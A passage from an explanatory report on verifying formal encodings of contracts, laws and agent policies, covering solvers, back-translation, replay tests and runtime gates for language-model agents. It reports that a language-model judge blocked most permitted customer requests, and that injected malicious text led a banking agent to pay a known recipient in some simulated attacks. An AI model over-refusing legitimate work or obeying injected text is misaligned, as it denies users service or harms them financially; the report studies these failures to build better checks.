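The settled fields become constraints in a *mixed-integer program*, a planning model in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let x be the number of units ordered in one period, and let z be 1 if the buyer places an order and 0 if not. Two constraints express the minimum order:

x ≥ MOQ · z

x ≤ M · z

M is a number larger than any plausible order. If z is 0, the second constraint forces x to 0. If z is 1, the first forces x to be at least the minimum. For the prices, each bracket k has a threshold τₖ and a variable uₖ, which is 1 if the order uses that bracket's price:

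u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = z

x ≥ τ₁u₁ + τ₂u₂ + τ₃u₃

Every order must use exactly one price and must reach the threshold for it.

An order of 120 units fails the first test because 120 is less than 150. At $12.00 each, it would have cost $1,440. An order of 150 units costs $1,695, at $11.30 each. The buyer pays $255 more for 30 extra units, or $8.50 for each, because the lower price applies to the whole order. The price constraints also prevent the planner from pricing 120 units at $11.30, which would understate the bill by $84.

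The order of 120 is valid if the volume condition holds. An engineer could encode the condition with one more yes-or-no variable, b, and the quarter's volume so far, V:

V ≥ 600 · b

x ≥ 150 · z − 50 · b

The variable b can be 1 only after 600 units, and the minimum then falls to 100. Even then, any order from 142 to 149 units costs more than an order of 150.

The formula depends on "volume", which the addendum does not define. If it means units ordered, a single large order could meet the condition on the first day of the quarter. If it means units delivered and the supplier caps shipments at 250 a month, the buyer has only 500 after two months. The lower minimum could then take effect only during the third month, with at most 150 units still to arrive that quarter. The parties need to settle the definition before anyone relies on b.

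Dates need the same care. An order placed on 31 July takes six weeks and arrives on 11 September. An order placed on 1 August takes ten weeks and arrives on 10 October, so ordering one day later delays delivery by 29 days.

### When the stricter reading is safe

If the order of precedence does not settle whether the minimum order is 100 or 150 units, Contract2Plan uses 150. An order of at least 150 units also meets a minimum of 100, so the plan complies either way. For the same reason, Contract2Plan uses the longer delivery time, the smaller cap on shipments and the longer interval between orders. Agarwal proves that, under two assumptions, a plan that satisfies all the stricter values also satisfies the true ones.

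One assumption, called *coverage*, is that the true value is among those the system found. If the search misses the addendum, the only minimum it finds is 100, so the order of 120 passes and no later step can correct the error. An auditor can at least check the file for gaps. If it contains Addendum No. 3, it should also contain Nos. 1 and 2.

The proof also assumes that a stricter value can only rule plans out, which is not always true for delivery times. If the planner assumes delivery will take ten weeks but the parts arrive after six, they may overfill a warehouse that would have had room a month later.

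Whether the stricter reading of an exception is safe depends on what the exception does. The volume condition only lowers the minimum, so the system can ignore it at the risk of ordering too much. The August-to-October exception lengthens the delivery time, so ignoring it would leave the buyer without parts. Other exceptions have no stricter reading. For example, a contract may say that the supplier owes damages for late delivery unless the buyer changed the order. The buyer may count on damages it won't receive if it ignores the exception, or give up a valid claim if it reads the exception broadly. Contract2Plan refers such ambiguous clauses to a person. It also forbids a substitute part unless it finds evidence of approval.

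### When no plan fits

Suppose a factory needs 300 units of the part in June. It has none in stock, the supplier has capped shipments at 250, there is no approved substitute, and the minimum order is 150. No plan satisfies all five constraints, and the buyer needs to know which of them conflict.

A *minimal conflicting set*, also called an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), is a group of constraints that cannot all hold together, but could if any one were removed. A program can find such a set by removing constraints one at a time. Without the minimum order, there is still no plan, so the program leaves that constraint out. Without the cap, a plan exists, so it puts the cap back. Four constraints remain: the need for 300 units, the empty stock, the cap and the lack of a substitute. The buyer then knows that negotiating a lower minimum would not help. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language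 Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) uses such sets to explain why a user's preferred alternative would be worse than the recommended plan.

A problem can have many minimal sets of conflicting constraints, and solvers generally aren't guaranteed to find the smallest one, according to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), a report on a widely used solver. Fixing one conflict may therefore expose another, so an auditor should not treat the reported set as a complete list of conflicts.

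Contract2Plan can also let the solver break each constraint j by an amount ξⱼ and minimise the weighted total, Σ wⱼξⱼ. In the example, the total violation is 50 units, and the weights determine whether the plan exceeds the supplier's cap by 50 or leaves the factory 50 short. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes how commercial solvers offer this method as a repair. The method is useful for locating a problem but risky as a repair, because a poorly chosen weight can let the solver break a binding term for a small penalty.

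After the diagnosis, Contract2Plan searches again for evidence on only the disputed fields, re-extracts them and rebuilds the model. If this still fails after a set number of attempts, it sends a person a specific question, such as which addendum governs the minimum for a part after a given date.

### What a misread clause costs

Agarwal used 500 invented purchasing problems to estimate the cost of misreading contract terms. Each problem had one item, five periods, a cheap supplier with a minimum order and a delivery time, and a more expensive source for emergencies. A program introduced errors at fixed rates, such as a 30% chance of making the minimum order too low and a 25% chance of making the delivery time too short. It then picked the cheapest of 59,049 possible schedules under the wrong terms and calculated what that schedule would cost under the true ones.

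In 83 of the 500 problems, or 16.6%, the plan included an order below the true minimum. The mean extra cost was $142, or 5.4% of the mean cost of the best plans. The median extra cost was zero, because the program happened to introduce no error in 265 problems. In 136 of the 235 problems with an error, the plan cost more than necessary. One in ten of all 500 plans cost at least $588 extra, and the worst cost $2,242 extra.

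No language model read any contract in this test. Agarwal chose the error rates, and the results depend on them. The test compared the plans with ones based on the true terms, which amounts to assuming a perfect checker, so it does not show how many errors Contract2Plan would catch. It does show that errors on the side of caution can raise costs. The plans cost $103 more on average when the only error was a minimum one step too high, and $161 more when the only error was a delivery time that was too long.

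### Translating a contract once

In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) tested a related system on real agreements. A language model translates each contract once into DACL, a formal language with building blocks for sequences of steps, conditions, number ranges and price formulas, and legal engineers review the translation. Each clause can have a start and end date, and the system's engine uses the version in force on the date of the event. When an invoice or insurance claim arrives, a small language model selects the clauses and passes the facts to the engine, which does the calculation.

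The test had 100 events for each of four contracts. The best of the language models that read the full contract every time was GPT-5.2 with a medium reasoning setting:

| Contract | GPT-5.2 | DACL |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 91% | 100% |
| Energy supply | 99% | 100% |
| Logistics | 46% | 98% |
| Municipal services | 95% | 100% |
| All 400 events | 82.8% | 99.5% |

The logistics contract, with 76 branches and price brackets, accounts for 54 of GPT-5.2's 69 errors. On the other three contracts, the gap is 95% versus 100%. In 71% of their errors, the language models tied the calculation to the wrong condition, for instance by using the rate for a different weight class. They almost never made arithmetic mistakes.

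Both of DACL's errors came from the small language model, which chose the wrong clause in one case and left out some facts in the other. The symbolic engine is deterministic, but it can still produce a wrong result when its input is wrong.

Sójka and Kowalczyk work at Delos AI, which runs the system commercially on more than 150 agreements, including the four in the test. The events were synthetic, though modelled on real traffic, and a language model judged whether each answer matched a separately written reference program. The competing models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better on the logistics contract. Most importantly, people had reviewed the translations before the test, so the 99.5% does not measure how often a language model translates a contract correctly. Sójka and Kowalczyk give no figure for that. A translation mistake repeats on every invoice until someone corrects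 it. DACL also cannot yet handle defeasible rules or terms such as "reasonable care".

A stable answer can also hide a contradiction in the contract itself. Sójka and Kowalczyk print two sample clauses from the logistics agreement. One locks the fuel surcharge on the date of the bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the cargo), while the other applies the surcharge in force on the date of service. If the diesel price moves into another bracket between those dates, the clauses lead to different bills, and the engine will always produce the one that the translation encodes.

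### Contradictions within a contract

ContractCheck looks for such contradictions before anyone signs. Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts*, built it for agreements on the sale of companies. They distinguish primary claims, such as payment of the price, from secondary claims, such as compensation, which arise only if something goes wrong. Let d be the day on which a party performs a claim, or −1 if that never happens. For every primary claim c with remedies s₁, s₂ and so on, the encoding requires:

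d(c) ≥ 0 or d(s₁) ≥ 0 or d(s₂) ≥ 0 or …

Either the party performs or a remedy follows. A solver then tests whether each claim can be performed and whether the contract as a whole can run to its end. For the whole contract, it looks for an outcome with as few breaches as possible.

In one example, Eva sells a pretzel bakery to Chris for €40,000 and must transfer it on day 28. Another clause makes a bank the owner, as security for Eva's debts. The solver returns a minimal conflicting set of two statements, that the bank is the owner and that Eva is the owner. The contract as a whole still passes, because Chris can pay on day 28, receive nothing and withdraw on day 29. A check that counts remedies as performance would miss the problem unless it also tested each claim separately.

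The solver also finds a conflict between deadlines. Chris may report a breach of warranty until day 42. Eva then has 28 days to fix it and another 14 to pay compensation, so payment may not be due until day 84, but the right to compensation expires on day 70.

Khoja and colleagues also planted five contradictions in a 21-page contract based on a standard template. In one, the smallest compensation payable was €20,000, but total liability was limited to €18,000 (1% of the €1.8 million price), so the seller would never have to pay. ContractCheck found all five, and each check took at most 0.03 seconds. Because the researchers translated the contract by hand and planted the contradictions themselves, the result does not show how many the tool would find in an unfamiliar contract.

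A language model can search for contradictions without a hand-made translation. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting errors in contracts. On one collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about nine in ten of the altered documents, but about half of its flags were false alarms. All four models tested were small or are now old. A search for contradictions may also miss an absent clause, because the remaining text can be consistent. The paper cites a US dispute in which a contract lacked a waiver of certain damages, and the resulting liability was $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee for the work.

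A consistent encoding can also differ from the contract it represents. Under the bakery contract, Eva owes €100 for every 100 pretzels that daily output falls below 10,000, but the encoding sets this penalty at €1,000. If the bakery can make only 8,000 pretzels a day, Chris is entitled to €2,000 under the contract and €20,000 under the encoding. Neither amount contradicts another clause, so a consistency check cannot detect the mistake.

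## Testing whether the encoded rules match their source

A plan checker would enforce the mistaken €1,000 penalty in the bakery encoding exactly as written, so every bill would be wrong. Later checks all use the encoding as their standard, so an auditor needs separate evidence that it matches its source.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a mismatch can do. From 2015, the government used it to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student claims a benefit for 13 fortnights without any income, then earns $2,000 in each of the other 13. The student owes nothing. Averaging turns the $26,000 into $1,000 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each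 dollar above $300, the program calculates an overpayment of $350 a fortnight, or $4,550 in all.

The arithmetic is correct, and the software would have passed a test against the department's own instructions, but the rule it applied did not match the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that the scheme's use of averaging neither gave accurate results nor complied with the legal provisions on income. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

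An auditor can test an encoding against its source in six ways: translate it back into words, compare it with a second encoding, try invented cases, check that the rules can be met at all, replay past decisions, and ask an expert to approve it.

### Translating the encoding back into words

In back-translation, a person or program turns the formula back into ordinary language, and a reviewer compares the result with the source. The translator should not have seen the source, or they might fill gaps in the formula from memory.

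*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses one fixed phrase for each operator, which keeps the translation exact. The formula G(p ⇒ F q) becomes "always, if p, then eventually q", and a program can recover the formula from the sentence. But exact sentences can be hard to read. "Always, eventually, the car is stationary" means that the car keeps coming to a stop, while "eventually, always, the car is stationary" means that it stops for good.

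Language models write more natural descriptions, which can hide errors. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested this on 587 policies that control who may open which files in Amazon's cloud. A model explained each policy. In a fresh session, it rebuilt the policy from the explanation alone and then explained the rebuilt version. For the reasoning models, the two explanations were 91% to 96% similar on average. Depending on the model, 36% to 94% of the rebuilt policies allowed exactly the same requests as the originals. So two policies can have nearly the same description and still give different people access.

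The models also had to predict whether a policy would allow or deny 20 sample requests, 10 of each kind. The reasoning models were right 59% to 68% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. Grok 3 did best, though newer models may do better. Still, a fluent description of a policy is weak evidence of what the policy does until someone tests the description on particular cases.

### Encoding the same text twice

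If two teams encode a text independently, differences between their encodings point to passages that support more than one reading. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act, and none of their rules matched exactly. When compared by meaning, about half of the terms matched, but only 3% of the rules did.

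Part of this disagreement is harmless, since coders can name and divide the same rule in different ways. In a second phase, the coders agreed on a common set of terms before they encoded the rules separately. Shared terms make the encodings easier to compare, but any mistake in those terms will appear in both encodings.

Even a speed limit can be encoded in more than one way. The Oxford Uehiro Centre describes an American experiment in which 52 programmers separately wrote software to issue speeding tickets from the recorded speed of a car on an hour-long commute. One choice they faced, according to a passage from the study quoted on Slashdot, was whether to count every reading above the limit as an offence or a whole stretch of speeding as one. With one reading per second, ten minutes of continuous speeding would be 600 offences under the first interpretation and one under the second.

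Language models make it easy to encode a rule twice, but their encodings disagree too. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) had two models, each at two settings for randomness, translate texts into temporal logic. All four formulas had the same meaning for 87% of short robot instructions, which averaged nine words, but for only 25% of sections of Virginia's driving law, which averaged 273 words.

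A solver can turn such a disagreement into a specific case for a person to judge. Given encodings A and B, it searches for a case that satisfies A and breaks B, and then for the reverse. If neither exists, the encodings are equivalent. In the purchasing addendum, for example, the minimum order falls once "volume" reaches 600 units. One team might read "volume" as units ordered and another as units delivered. The solver could then return a case in which a buyer has ordered 600 units, received 250, and now wants another 120. The first encoding allows the new order and the second forbids it. A purchasing manager can say which is right without reading a formula.

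*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) applies this method to nine model-written encodings of each of ten provisions of EU law. Structural similarity between two encodings did not predict how often they decided cases differently. Some of the disagreements matched disputes among legal commentators, which more careful encoding cannot settle. The method relies on a language model to match the terms of the two encodings and write out each scenario, and the model can get either wrong.

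### Cases that should pass and cases that should fail

Invented cases test an encoding directly, and the best ones lie close to a boundary. For the addendum, an ordinary order of 149 units should fail and one of 150 should pass. Orders placed on 31 July and 1 August test the change in delivery time. A tester needs both compliant and violating cases, because a rule that allows everything or blocks everything could pass a test that used only one kind.

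The expected answers must come from the source. A tester who worked out the student's benefit fortnight by fortnight from the statute would have caught the income averaging with that one case, but a tester who used the department's formula would have found nothing wrong.

Language models can also write the test cases. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system by Zwerdling and colleagues that generates compliant and violating examples from a written policy, then rewrites the encoded rules until they pass these tests. The quality of the resulting rules depends on the examples, which may be wrong if the model has misread the policy.

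Examples can also come from the encoding, and a person can then judge whether they fit the source. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that draws example traces for a formula so that an engineer can see where the formula departs from its intended meaning. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, found the tool useful for their own formulas.

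Saha and colleagues used examples to test their translation system, NeuroSTAR. It compares several candidate formulas, finds traces on which they differ, has a language model judge which of these the text allows, and revises the formulas until they converge. On two sets of short instructions, from which the researchers had removed ambiguous items, it matched the reference formula in 96% and 100% of cases. Most sections of Virginia's driving law have no reference formula, so for each section the researchers took one shortest trace that broke the generated formula and asked two people whether it also broke the law, with a third to settle disagreements. The trace was judged to break the law for 89 of 106 sections.

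This condition is necessary for a correct formula but far from sufficient, because one trace cannot show whether the formula also forbids lawful driving or misses other violations. For example, Virginia's section on aggressive driving lists several kinds of conduct, including speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. NeuroSTAR's formula was G(¬aggressive driving). The shortest trace that breaks it has a car "driving aggressively", which any reader would call a violation, but a monitor could not use the formula to recognise aggressive driving.

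Saha and colleagues identify missing vocabulary of this kind as the main limitation. NeuroSTAR could use only the 352 basic terms that a language model had drawn from the laws. Its encodings often omitted distances, speeds, and the names of particular roads and counties because none of the terms covered them. An auditor can check for this without reading formulas by marking every number, place and defined category in the source and confirming that the encoding has a term for each.

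### Rules that nobody can satisfy

A program can check on its own whether a set of rules contradicts itself, or whether a rule is so weak that nothing could break it. These checks take little compute, but passing them is weak evidence that the rules match their source in meaning. In tests of *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86% of the formulas passed both checks, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference, so more than half passed both and still differed from it.

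An encoded rule must also satisfy *reachability*, which means that the system can get to a state where the rule permits the action. Yu and colleagues found that language models often produce rules that fail this test. Their system, NOMOS, turns a written policy into a runtime gate for customer-service agents, which are language models that use software tools to look up bookings, change orders or issue refunds. A language model reads each clause five times and proposes rules, choosing conditions such as "the user has confirmed" from a fixed list. A prohibition blocks a tool while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks the tool until its condition holds. NOMOS stores each rule with the sentence it came from.

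A program then examines every proposed rule with two small tables. One lists the tools that can make each condition true, and the other lists the information that each condition needs. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidates for an airline policy and 13% for a retail policy:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
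| The rule needs information that the tool does not receive | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The first defect is a deadlock. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of a conversation, and the language model made authentication a precondition for every tool. But the agent needs one of two tools to authenticate anyone, which find a customer by email address or by name and postcode. The rule blocked both, so no conversation could have got past its first step. NOMOS found the problem by comparing the list of blocked tools with the list of tools that can authenticate, and removed those two from the rule.

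Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained after a majority vote and the removal of duplicates. To see what the checks contributed, the researchers ran a separate extraction with all of them switched off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model produced some of the same defects. NOMOS examines each rule separately, so it can miss a deadlock in which each of two rules blocks the tools that would satisfy the other.

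### Replaying past decisions

An encoded rule can run without errors and still mean the opposite of its source. While developing NOMOS, Yu and colleagues compiled a telecom policy that told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The language model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule had no structural defect and passed every static check.

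The researchers found this by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task, and checking which of its actions the new rules would have refused. The ban would have stopped 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%), and NOMOS flags any combination of rule and tool that refuses at least 90% of such actions. The same condition applied to a tool for resuming a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls, so the researchers kept that part of the rule.

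No airline or retail rule reached the 90% mark. The highest refusal rate was 83%, for a rule that refused five of six bookings. Most refusals of this kind occurred because the agent had made two changes after the customer said "yes" once, while the rule required a "yes" for each change. A high refusal rate can therefore result from an agent's bad habit in the recordings as well as from a bad rule, and someone has to read the conversations to find out which.

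The value of a replay depends on who made the past decisions. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) tests encoded rules on the legal status of small and medium-sized Korean companies. It notes that earlier projects compared their encodings with an authority's own software, a calculator, other encodings or a single official outcome, and that none used independent records of real outcomes across successive versions of the law. Agreement with an authority's own software only shows that two programs do the same thing. Robodebt would have perfectly matched the department's past debt notices, even though numerous tribunal rulings had already struck down the use of income averaging while the scheme was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A replay against those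 rulings would have shown mismatches. A replay also needs to test each past case against the version of the rule that applied on its date.

### What the compiled rules changed

Yu and colleagues then ran simulated customers through a standard set of airline and retail tasks, with and without the gate. They counted only actions that changed something, such as a cancellation or refund. To avoid grading the rules against themselves, they measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules:

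| Policy | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 actions (66.3%) | 3 of 116 actions (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 actions (30.8%) | 40 of 582 actions (6.9%) |

The airline agent took only a third as many actions with the gate, because the gate refused 226 attempts. It still completed 47.6% of its tasks, compared with 39.2% without the gate, though the difference on a single attempt could be due to chance. Retail performance hardly changed.

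Some of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy. If one confirmation may cover several announced changes, the violation rate without the gate is only 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop, though the gate still lowers these rates to 2.6% and 5.3%.

The researchers also tested the hand-written rules by asking another language model to judge 160 actions. The model disagreed with the rules on 77 of them. Most of the disagreements were matters of interpretation or mistakes by the model, but three exposed gaps in the hand-written retail rules. Once the researchers had filled the gaps, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. More than half of the remaining retail violations involved two clauses that NOMOS had never encoded. It had extracted rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail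 policy.

The test also shows that two encodings can share a mistake. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows cabin upgrades on them. Both the compiled rules and the hand-written ones blocked every update to a basic economy booking. In a replay, the hand-written rules matched all 228 of the gate's airline refusals, even though at least four were wrong. The researchers noticed the mistake only when they compared individual refusals with the full policy.

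In another case, an encoded condition was weaker than its clause. A policy for a banking agent forbade any change that the user had not requested, but the condition treated every payment to a known recipient as requested. In 8 of 288 simulated attacks, malicious text led the agent to send money to a known recipient, and the gate allowed the payment.

### How accurately language models translate law

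NeuroSTAR's results show a wide gap between short instructions and statutes. Results for other systems are harder to compare, because researchers measure different things.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, derive duties and prohibitions from 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law. Their system labels each provision with the road features and events it covers, and retrieves it only if the current scene has all of them. A small language model then extracts what the driver must or must not do. The researchers compared the output with requirements they had written by hand for 896 combinations of features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, roughly twice the other methods' best scores of 0.364 and 0.390.

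These scores measure shared words. "Reduce speed before the crossing" and "reduce speed after the crossing" share four of five words and would score 0.8, although a driver who confused them could hit someone. The system's field test is more persuasive. At a national competition in China, the system monitored 20 automated vehicles in 15 scenarios and found that 85% of the vehicles crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed its results.

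Bayless and colleagues (2025) developed a method for translating policy documents into formulas for a solver, which Amazon uses in a product called Automated Reasoning checks. According to *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026), the method stores every formula with an ordinary-language version that a reviewer can compare with the source. Akinfaderin and Subramanian, who work at Amazon Web Services, used the method to encode accounting and securities rules for a system that answers financial questions. Adding the rules raised the share of correct answers by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. But their system puts the rules in a language model's instructions without enforcing them. The figure measures the quality of the answers, which a rule could improve even if it matched its source imperfectly.

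### Whether people can review formal rules

Most of these methods eventually require a person to approve something. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people do this with formal rules. They showed 62 adults the starting position of a simple game of capture the flag and a set of constraints on one team's movements. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the constraints would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet them.

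On average, participants gave the right answer 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval, and were usually right about valid specifications but wrong about those that allowed a loss, which a reviewer most needs to catch. They were almost equally confident when right and when wrong. Knowledge of formal methods helped somewhat, but those who had it tended to be overconfident.

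Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. An exact translation back into English may therefore not be enough for a reviewer. The task was harder than comparing a formula with a sentence, because participants also had to work out the consequences for the game. Even so, an auditor should not accept a signature under a page of formulas as proof of a careful review. Auditors can test reviewers by planting a few wrong rules among the real ones and counting how many they find.

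Reviewers do better when a program works out the consequences for them. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers built a tool that calculates exactly which files a policy makes available. A language model then shortens the result, and the tool measures how closely the short version agrees with the exact one, which it shows instead if the match is too poor. They gave 41 graduate students and software engineers two review tasks, first with the raw policies and then with the summaries:

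| Task | Correct with raw policy | Correct with summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything a policy allows | 61% | 100% |
| Give an example of unintended access | 71% | 85% |
| List access added by a revision | 44% | 95% |
| List access removed by a revision | 39% | 93% |

In the last two tasks, the revision changed the policy's text without changing what it allowed, and most people who read the raw text reported changes that did not exist. Everyone saw the raw policies first, so some of the gain may come from practice. The researchers estimate that practice alone would have raised the lowest score to about 70%. The study used only two scenarios, but the gain is large enough to suggest that reviewers should see what a rule allows as well as how it is written.

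Another approach is to ask a reviewer to approve the conditions one at a time. In Vatsa, Shome and colleagues' *AUTOCEDAR* (2026), the reviewer, who can be a person or another language model, sees each condition in plain English beside the sentence it came from. The system uses the approved conditions to calculate what the finished policy must allow and must forbid, and a solver checks the policy against both. The result was equivalent to an independently prepared policy in 178 of 200 test cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

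The reviewer must also approve the vocabulary. Suppose a musician wants to let only her band download her new album. If the system records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download it. The system needs to record which band each person belongs to. No later check can find this omission, because every check uses the same vocabulary.

Finally, the person who signs off needs the authority to decide how to interpret an unclear rule. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a regulation on tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel, and finds the text so unclear in places that programmers end up deciding what is legal. The sign-off should therefore list the doubtful interpretations, who chose each one and what advice they received.

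Robodebt's officials received advice, but The New Daily reports that the inquiry heard evidence that bureaucrats ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. The scheme ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful, according to a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

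## Checking a plan before it runs and each action as it is taken

Once reviewers have approved an encoding, both the plan checker and the runtime gate can apply it. The plan checker can examine every action before the plan runs, but it has to predict what each one will do. Because the gate checks each action as it is taken, it can use the real results of earlier actions, though it cannot check later ones in advance.

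### Checking a plan step by step

A plan checker simulates a plan as a series of changes to a list of facts, S. It starts with the recorded facts and then works through the plan:

1. Take the next action. If one of its preconditions is not in S, stop and report the action and the missing fact.
2. Test the invariants that must hold while the action runs.
3. Remove the facts that the action makes false and add those it makes true, so that S becomes (S \ removed) ∪ added.
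4. Test the rules that must hold at every step. Return to step 1 if any actions remain.
5. Test the temporal rules that require something to happen by the end, and then test the goal.

The first failure ends the check. Here is one way to encode the screw plan from Wickramarachchi and colleagues, with illustrative preconditions and effects:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up screw 12 | gripper empty | robot holds screw 12; gripper no longer empty |
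| Align it with hole A | robot holds screw 12 | screw 12 aligned with hole A |
| Insert it | robot holds screw 12; screw 12 aligned with hole A | screw 12 in hole A |
| Tighten it | screw 12 in hole A; threads match; Phillips driver on the arm | screw 12 tight |
| Verify the torque | screw 12 tight | torque verified |

If the recorded facts include an empty gripper and a Phillips driver on the arm, the full plan passes. Each action supplies what the next one needs, the requested torque stays within the 0.6 Nm limit, and the plan ends with a tight screw and a verified torque, which is the goal. If nobody had recorded the driver, the check would stop at the fourth action, because the plan has no step for fetching one.

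Without the align step, inserting becomes the second action. The checker finds "robot holds screw 12" in the list but not "screw 12 aligned with hole A", so it stops and reports that a fact required by the second action is missing. A program that tested only the goal would have approved the shortened plan, because the last two actions still produce a tight screw and a verified torque.

Without the last step, the preconditions of the four remaining actions still hold, but the plan breaks the temporal rule G(tighten ⇒ F verify), which requires a torque check at some point after every tightening.

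The check relies on the table being correct. If the engineer had forgotten to make alignment a precondition of inserting, the checker would have approved the plan that lacks the align step. The checker also treats "threads match" as true, although that claim depends on the vision model's uncertain reading.

### Who checks the checker

A bug in the plan checker could let bad plans through, so an auditor needs a reason to trust it. The usual approach keeps the trusted part small. The planner may be a huge program or a neural network, but the plan it produces is a certificate that a short, independent program can check. This program replays the plan and confirms that it reaches the goal within the rules. A bug in the planner can then waste time but cannot get a bad plan approved.

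Even a short checker can go wrong if the planning language is ambiguous, because ambiguities lead to different views of which plans are correct. For example, if one action holds the gripper until second 5 and another takes it at second 5, a checker has to decide whether they conflict. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) defines a correct plan exactly for PDDL 2.1, a language for planning problems in which actions take time and can overlap. The researchers wrote the definition in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They then wrote a plan checker, proved in Isabelle/HOL that it follows the definition, and found it practical in tests. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) applies formal verification to a planner itself.

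Such a proof leaves an auditor with fewer things to trust, but the auditor must still trust the core of the proof-checking program, the software that turns the verified code into a running program, and the definition of a correct plan. The proof also does not show whether the table of preconditions and effects describes the real robot.

A claim that no plan exists is harder to check than a plan, because there is nothing to replay. If a planner wrongly reported that no plan existed for the factory that needed 300 units, the buyer might renegotiate a contract for no reason. A conflicting set leaves less to check, but someone still has to confirm that its members conflict. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) covers problems with timed actions, using certificates that no plan exists and a formally verified way to check them.

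### Symbolic checks and neural judges

A company could skip the encoding and ask a second language model whether each plan obeys the written rules. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue for symbolic checks wherever people can state the constraints exactly, checking takes little computation compared with solving, and violations have serious consequences.

The main example is sudoku. The neural solver SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on, but only 3.2% of a set with fewer digits filled in. A stronger network, AKOrN, solved 89.5% of the harder set. A symbolic program can check an answer in less than a microsecond, while a network takes about ten milliseconds to produce one. The check also identifies exactly which answers are wrong, so a conventional solver can handle the 10.5% of puzzles that AKOrN failed to solve.

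Certificates are useful even when the networks are accurate, because an accuracy of 99.9% is measured over many answers and doesn't show whether the plan in dispute is one of the failures. Kong and colleagues also want the check to be compulsory, because language models sometimes answer without calling the tool they should use, or ignore its result.

Sudoku solvers are not judges, however. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, compared a symbolic gate directly with a language model that judged each action. They used 280 customer-service tasks in seven settings, such as a bank, a hotel and a library. The rules permitted the customer's request in some tasks and forbade it in others:

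| Method | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Language-model judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Symbolic gate | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The judge was as safe as the gate, but it blocked most of the legitimate work. The comparison favours the gate in one respect, because the benchmark supplies its rules as explicit logical trees that the researchers could compile. The agent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is now old, and a newer judge might block less. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for the gate.

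In another test, on records of unsafe behaviour by agents, the same symbolic method missed cases that depended on the meaning of what happened rather than the order of actions. These misses are the best argument for neural judges, which can apply rules that nobody has formalized, such as the duty not to hinder other road users.

In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) try to make such judgements more dependable. A language model reads a plan and a rule in ordinary English, decides whether the plan complies and gives its reasons. A formal checker also tests each training plan against an encoded version of the rule, which shows whether the language model was right. A small network then learns to tell correct judgements from mistaken ones. When a new rule has no encoding, the network estimates the probability that the language model has judged the plan correctly.

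RepV was right more than 90% of the time in each of four driving and navigation settings. That makes it useful for finding plans that need a closer look, but it could still be wrong about nearly one plan in ten. Its probability estimate also depends on new cases resembling those used for calibration, which may not be true of a new kind of rule.

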